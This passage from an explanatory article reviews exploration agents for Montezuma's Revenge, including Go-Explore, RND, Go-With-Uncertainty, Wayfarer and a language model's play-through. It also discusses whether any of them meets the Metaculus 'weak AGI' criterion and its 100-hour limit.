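It is less clear how well the shrunken images would work in other games. They contain no facts about Montezuma's Revenge, but Ecoffet and colleagues chose the image size and number of shades by testing many combinations. In an online discussion of the announcement, a critic suggested that the images worked because little on the screen moves except Joe, so they effectively show his position. Joost Huizinga, one of Go-Explore's developers, replied that the team had been surprised by how well the images worked and that they would probably do poorly in 3D games.

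The results on Pitfall support the critic. Many of Pitfall's rooms look almost the same but require different actions. With the settings from Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore reached 22 of Pitfall's 255 rooms and found no reward. When it used the character's position and room number instead, it reached all 255 rooms, and the final agents averaged 59,494 points.

### Was it just exhaustive search?

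Some critics in the same discussion dismissed Go-Explore as an exhaustive search followed by imitation. The search is not literally exhaustive, because 18 possible actions give more than 10¹²⁵ different sequences of 100 decisions, too many for any computer to try. Go-Explore instead treats many states as one cell and keeps only the best known route to each cell.

Access to the emulator had also not been enough for earlier planning algorithms, which try out actions in a copy of the game before choosing one. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the standard planner UCT scored zero. It looks a limited distance ahead, chooses its next action by the game points it finds, and then starts planning again. If the nearest points are too far away, it has no basis for choosing. Fractal Monte Carlo, which favours unfamiliar states, scored 5,600, but it also starts planning again after each action. It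 keeps no lasting record of where it has been, so it can move back and forth between the same few places.

Planners could do better, however. One participant in the discussion reported a score of 14,900 from a 2016 bachelor's thesis. Its program added a few rules for this game to a general planner that had scored 540. The program avoided exploring the same position in the same room twice, and it penalized opening certain doors so that it would not waste keys. The author described 14,900 as the maximum possible without finishing the first level.

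The thesis shows that a planner with some knowledge of the game could beat the average score RND later achieved, at least in a deterministic emulator. Its rule about positions also resembles Go-Explore's cells. But Go-Explore scored much higher, with an average top score of 148,220 in its first phase with domain knowledge.

A better version of the criticism is that the first phase is a search algorithm and does not belong in a ranking of learning agents. Ecoffet and colleagues compare it to graph search, a family of methods for finding routes between connected points. The agent that plays the game in the end is a trained neural network, but it learned from solutions that the search had already found.

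### Returning by playing

Ecoffet and colleagues had suggested that Go-Explore could avoid both saved states and deterministic training by using a goal-conditioned policy, a network that receives the screen and a target cell and learns to reach that cell. Because this network would train with randomness from the start, it would need no separate robustification. It should also avoid the highway problem, since a policy that has to reach the other side reliably will learn to take the bridge. They expected the main drawback to be that this approach would need much more computation.

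The team presented a policy-based version in *First return, then explore*, published in *Nature* in 2021. Technology Networks' *Algorithm Racks Up Superhuman Scores in 55 Classic Atari Games* reported that Go-Explore outperformed humans and the best rival algorithms on those 55 games. A survey, *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), ranked Go-Explore's results on Montezuma's Revenge as the best, above the human world record.

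Irpan wrote in 2018 that a solution would deserve attention if it used sticky actions throughout training and had no control over where the agent started. The policy-based version gives up that control when it returns to a cell, because the agent has to get there by playing the game.

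## The Metaculus criterion and the agents measured against it

Irpan's conditions were about how an agent trains. A forecasting question from January 2020 added conditions on how long the agent may play and what else the same system must be able to do.

### The terms

Metaculus question 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), invites forecasters to name a date. The full terms, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), call for a single system that can do four things:

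1. Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, which checks whether the system knows what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
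4. Learn Montezuma's Revenge from "just visual inputs and standard controls" and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system must also be "unified". It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays. This rules out a bundle of specialist programs, one for each test.

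An RND run had already visited all 24 rooms in 2018. The criterion is difficult because it requires a system to do this within 100 hours and also pass the other three tests.

At the end of October 2025, the question was still open. About 1,700 people had made forecasts, and the estimate was 17 October 2027. The estimate had once been 18 October 2025, according to the creator of a separate prediction market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

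### One hundred hours in frames

At 60 frames a second, the time limit works out as

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 60 frames = 21.6 million frames

or 5.4 million decisions at four frames each. Random play, which finds the first key about once in half a million decisions, would find it roughly ten times in the whole budget. The table converts the training of the earlier agents into hours of play.

| Agent and stage | Frames | Hours of play | Result |
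|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 50 million | 230 | 15 rooms visited |
| RND, standard run | 1.97 billion | 9,100 | Mean score of 8,152 |
| RND, 32 parallel games | 1.6 billion | 7,400 | All 24 rooms in one run of ten |
| Go-Explore, first phase | 640 million | 2,960 | First level finished |
| Go-Explore, first phase with domain knowledge | 58 million | 270 | First level finished |
| Go-Explore, second phase | Over 4 billion | Over 18,500 | A policy that copes with chance |

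Playing many games in parallel gets researchers their results sooner but doesn't reduce the total hours of play. The RND run that found every room used up to 74 times the hours of play that the Metaculus criterion allows.

Two agents in the table come within a factor of three of the limit, but neither meets the criterion. The pseudo-count agent fell nine rooms short. Go-Explore with domain knowledge finished a level, but that doesn't require visiting every room. It also did so by loading saved states, which is hard to reconcile with "standard controls" because a player can't load a saved state with a joystick.

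A related Metaculus question, number 5460, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), sets a much smaller budget of 30 minutes, which is 108,000 frames or 27,000 decisions. Random play has about a one in twenty chance of finding even the first key in that time, so an agent that starts with no knowledge would usually have no reward to learn from. Any system that succeeds will therefore almost certainly rely on skills or knowledge gained elsewhere.

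The median Metaculus forecast for this question kept moving later. In December 2024 it was 27 July 2025. It had moved to 29 January 2026 by May 2025 and to 28 February 2026 by August. All three dates were six to nine months away when forecast. Only about 60 people had made forecasts, and the question can stay open until 2035.

### Higher scores from longer training

Forecasters also overestimated how fast scores would rise. In early 2021, 35 of them predicted the highest score that a model without domain knowledge would reach by 14 February 2023. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) records a median forecast of 1.08 million. The question resolved at 43,791, which Go-Explore had already reached.

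The score rose substantially in May 2026, when Mhammedi and Cohan of Google published Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU). It combines RND's measure of novelty with saved states. Like Go-Explore, GowU searches first and then trains a policy with the backward algorithm, but it needs no cells and keeps sticky actions on.

The search runs 128 copies of the game, called particles, in four groups of 32. Each group repeats the following steps:

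1. Every particle picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 decisions, stopping early if it scores.
2. Among the particles that have not lost a life, the algorithm picks a winner. This is the one with the most points or, in a tie, the one whose screen gives the largest RND prediction error.
3. Particles that lost a life restart from the winner's saved state, and the others carry on from where they are.
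4. After 10 to 20 rounds of this, the whole group moves to the winner's state.

If every particle in a group dies, the group goes back one to three saved states and tries again. Points are rare, so novelty usually determines the winner.

Mhammedi and Cohan use a toy problem to show why copying the survivors helps. A path has D forks, and at each fork one branch leads on while the other leads into a trap. Inside a trap, two thirds of the particles die at every step. A lone walker takes the right branch every time with probability 1/2^D, which for 20 forks is about one in a million. Now suppose that a large population is walking and that copies of the survivors replace the dead. If x is the expected share of particles on the right path before a fork, the share after it is

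x′ = 3x / (2(1 + 2x))

The share starts at 1 and falls to 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, but it never drops below 1/4. Half the particles on the path go wrong at each fork, but the traps kill them quickly enough for copies of the others to make up the loss. Mhammedi and Cohan designed this example to suit the method, and they note that any fixed search strategy would fail on some other arrangement of branches. Montezuma's Revenge fits the example fairly well where a mistake kills Joe at once, but less well where the mistake is wasting a key.

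The best routes averaged 98,249 points across 100 searches of 400 million frames each. When Mhammedi and Cohan picked winners at random instead of by novelty, the search did not finish the first level. RND had used the same kind of novelty signal as a reward and averaged 8,152 points after about five times as many frames. The signal may therefore have been good enough in 2018, and the problem may have been training a policy to follow it. However, the comparison is confounded because the search used saved states and RND did not.

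The final policies averaged 196,312 points with sticky actions. The ten training runs ranged from 130,501 to 263,111. For comparison, Mhammedi and Cohan list 43,791 for Go-Explore without domain knowledge and scores for two newer agents that rely on exploration bonuses:

- MEME, the successor to an agent called Agent57, scored 9,429.
- BYOL-Hindsight scored about 14,517, a figure they read off a graph. It pays a bonus for errors in predicting a compressed description of future screens, with an adjustment for randomness.

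Both are much closer to RND's 2018 scores than to GowU's. Go-Explore with domain knowledge, at 666,474, remains well ahead of all of them.

GowU's search also found an undocumented bug. In the middle room of each level, which holds a torch and a rolling skull, Joe can jump left from the right-hand rope and hit the skull's platform. If he is carrying a key, the game takes it and awards points. Because the first room's key reappears, Joe can repeat this forever without leaving the level, and a search that ranks points above novelty would stay there. Mhammedi and Cohan therefore wrote code that recognises the room and the jump on the screen and treats the particle as dead. This code relies on knowledge of the specific game, but they used it only to block the exploit, not to guide the search.

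Some of the best policies use the returning key legitimately by moving back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key reappears, which can be quicker than fetching keys from distant rooms. This matters for the Metaculus question because an agent can finish more levels and score more points while exploring fewer rooms.

GowU also misses the time limit by more than RND did. One search takes about 1,850 hours of play, although it ran in under 11 hours on more than a hundred processors. Each policy learned from ten searches and then trained for another 15 to 20 billion frames. That training alone amounts to 69,000 to 93,000 hours of play, or roughly eight to ten and a half years.

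### Learning with less experience

Wayfarer, an agent from October 2026 by Lintunen and Machado, comes closer to the limit. It plays one game at a time, without saved states, for 200 million frames, or about 930 hours. It learns skills, called options, that each last several decisions, and it can choose a skill whenever it could choose a single joystick action.

Wayfarer discovers these skills without using the game's points. One network learns a handful of numerical features that change slowly as the agent plays, and that tend to change most when the agent passes between poorly connected regions, such as two rooms. Each feature u yields two skills, one that earns a reward for raising it and one for lowering it. Over n steps, the reward for raising it is

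r = u(screen n steps later) − u(current screen)

If a feature has the value 0.1 on one side of a door and 0.8 on the other, crossing earns 0.7. Wayfarer learns five such features and so has ten skills. With them, it can reach the first key in a handful of choices instead of about 70. After 0.4% of training, when the agent had seen only the first room, Lintunen and Machado tried two of its skills in rooms it had never visited. The skills still led Joe along ropes, down ladders and away from skulls.

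Wayfarer averaged 4,187 points over five runs, with a median of 5,108, which is about the level of the average human. DreamerV3, an agent that practises inside its own learned model of the game, averaged 1,829 after the same number of frames. Wayfarer's result is impressive for so little experience, but it still used nine times as much as the Metaculus criterion allows, and a score near 5,000 does not show that an agent has explored all 24 rooms.

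All these trained agents also fail the "unified" condition. They output only joystick moves, so none of them could explain an SAT answer or describe the room it was in.

### A language model plays the game

Language models, by contrast, can converse, solve mathematics problems from images and describe what they see, but were weak at acting on it. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* reports that Operator, an early OpenAI agent that controls a computer through its screen, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours when playing games.

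In September 2026, Joey Krug reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had played Montezuma's Revenge through level 3. Stegmüller reports in *Nach über 23 Stunden durchgespielt* that the developer cozyblaze also had Astra play the puzzle game Portal, and that it reached the closing credits after more than 23 hours.

Whether Krug's run meets the Metaculus criterion depends on several points, including how to treat the time the model spends thinking. A language model may need seconds to choose a move, so in practice the game has to pause. The limit is on the "equivalent" of real-time play, which most naturally means time on the game's own clock. Emulators also pause for trained agents. Pausing makes jumping over a skull easier than it is for a person with a joystick, but the terms don't forbid it.

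On that reading, 100 hours should be plenty. In its best game, Go-Explore finished a level about every 72 seconds, so three levels would take less than four minutes. A player a hundred times slower would need six hours. Astra would have exceeded the limit only if it needed very many attempts.

The room count is a bigger obstacle. A player can finish a level after visiting 15 of its 24 rooms, and one who knows the shortest route has no reason to enter the other nine, so playing through level 3 doesn't show that Astra visited all 24 rooms. This may be easy to fix, because a user can tell a language model to visit every room, whereas RND couldn't take instructions. The terms also don't require an agent to visit all 24 in a single game, and the count for RND covered a whole training run.

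Astra would also have to work from the screen alone. The run would not count if the software around the model supplied Joe's coordinates or the contents of the game's memory.

Whether Astra "learns" the game is the hardest point to settle. People have written about Montezuma's Revenge for decades, and the model may well have been trained on walkthroughs that list which keys to save and which doors to open. A walkthrough helps less than a human demonstration because it gives the plan but not the timing of the jumps. On a strict reading of the criterion, the skill must come from the 100 hours of play, and a player who already knows the map has skipped most of the exploration.

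The wording of the SAT clause supports a looser reading. It limits how many past exams the training data can contain but allows other mathematics problems. The author was evidently thinking about prior exposure, yet set no such limit for the game. A person who looked at a map before playing would also normally be said to have learned the game.

Results on unfamiliar games offer some indirect evidence. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in new interactive environments, where a walkthrough from the training data should not help. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports 62.7% on its semi-private set in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using a standard setup that lets the model keep notes. The two figures presumably come from different setups. Even the lower score shows that Astra can work out many games it has never read about,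 though it does not show that Astra did so here.

### A useful test or a technicality?

The Metaculus criterion requires a "unified" system, so it can't be met by combining GPT-3, an early large language model that could write but not play the game, with Agent57, which could only play. The Operator essay cites these two systems to argue that the question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020 and stays open because of Montezuma's Revenge. That argument is unconvincing as an account of the 2020 systems, since neither had the full range of abilities the criterion requires.

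The complaint is stronger for a model like Astra. If the only thing missing is a record of nine optional rooms in a 1984 video game, the delay is weak evidence of how general the system is. The delay could also distort other forecasts. A companion Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median forecast in October 2025 was 32.8. If both questions use the same definition of weak AGI, a late start date would make that interval look shorter than it was.

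The game does, however, test abilities that the rest of the list leaves out. The Winograd and SAT tests consist of separate questions and the Turing test is a conversation, so text is good preparation for all three. Montezuma's Revenge requires a system to act on what it sees, survive its mistakes, and give up points now to get through a door much later. For years, language models could do much of the rest of the list but could not play the game, so the clause did separate two kinds of ability. The time limit also tests efficiency, and trained agents still fail that test by a wide margin.

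A precise clause also leaves less to opinion. The separate prediction market depended on whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One trader there bet against weak AGI arriving by the end of 2025 because of the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements. Another commenter was interested in betting but considered industry experts too biased to decide the outcome, and asked for a definition instead.

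The Metaculus question leaves some room for judgement. It can resolve through a direct demonstration, or through a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the terms, so OpenAI could prompt a resolution without anyone staging all four tests. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, so a slow ruling need not delay it. If a recording showed Astra entering all 24 rooms while playing from screen images alone, the three judges would have little to dispute except how to interpret the word "learn".
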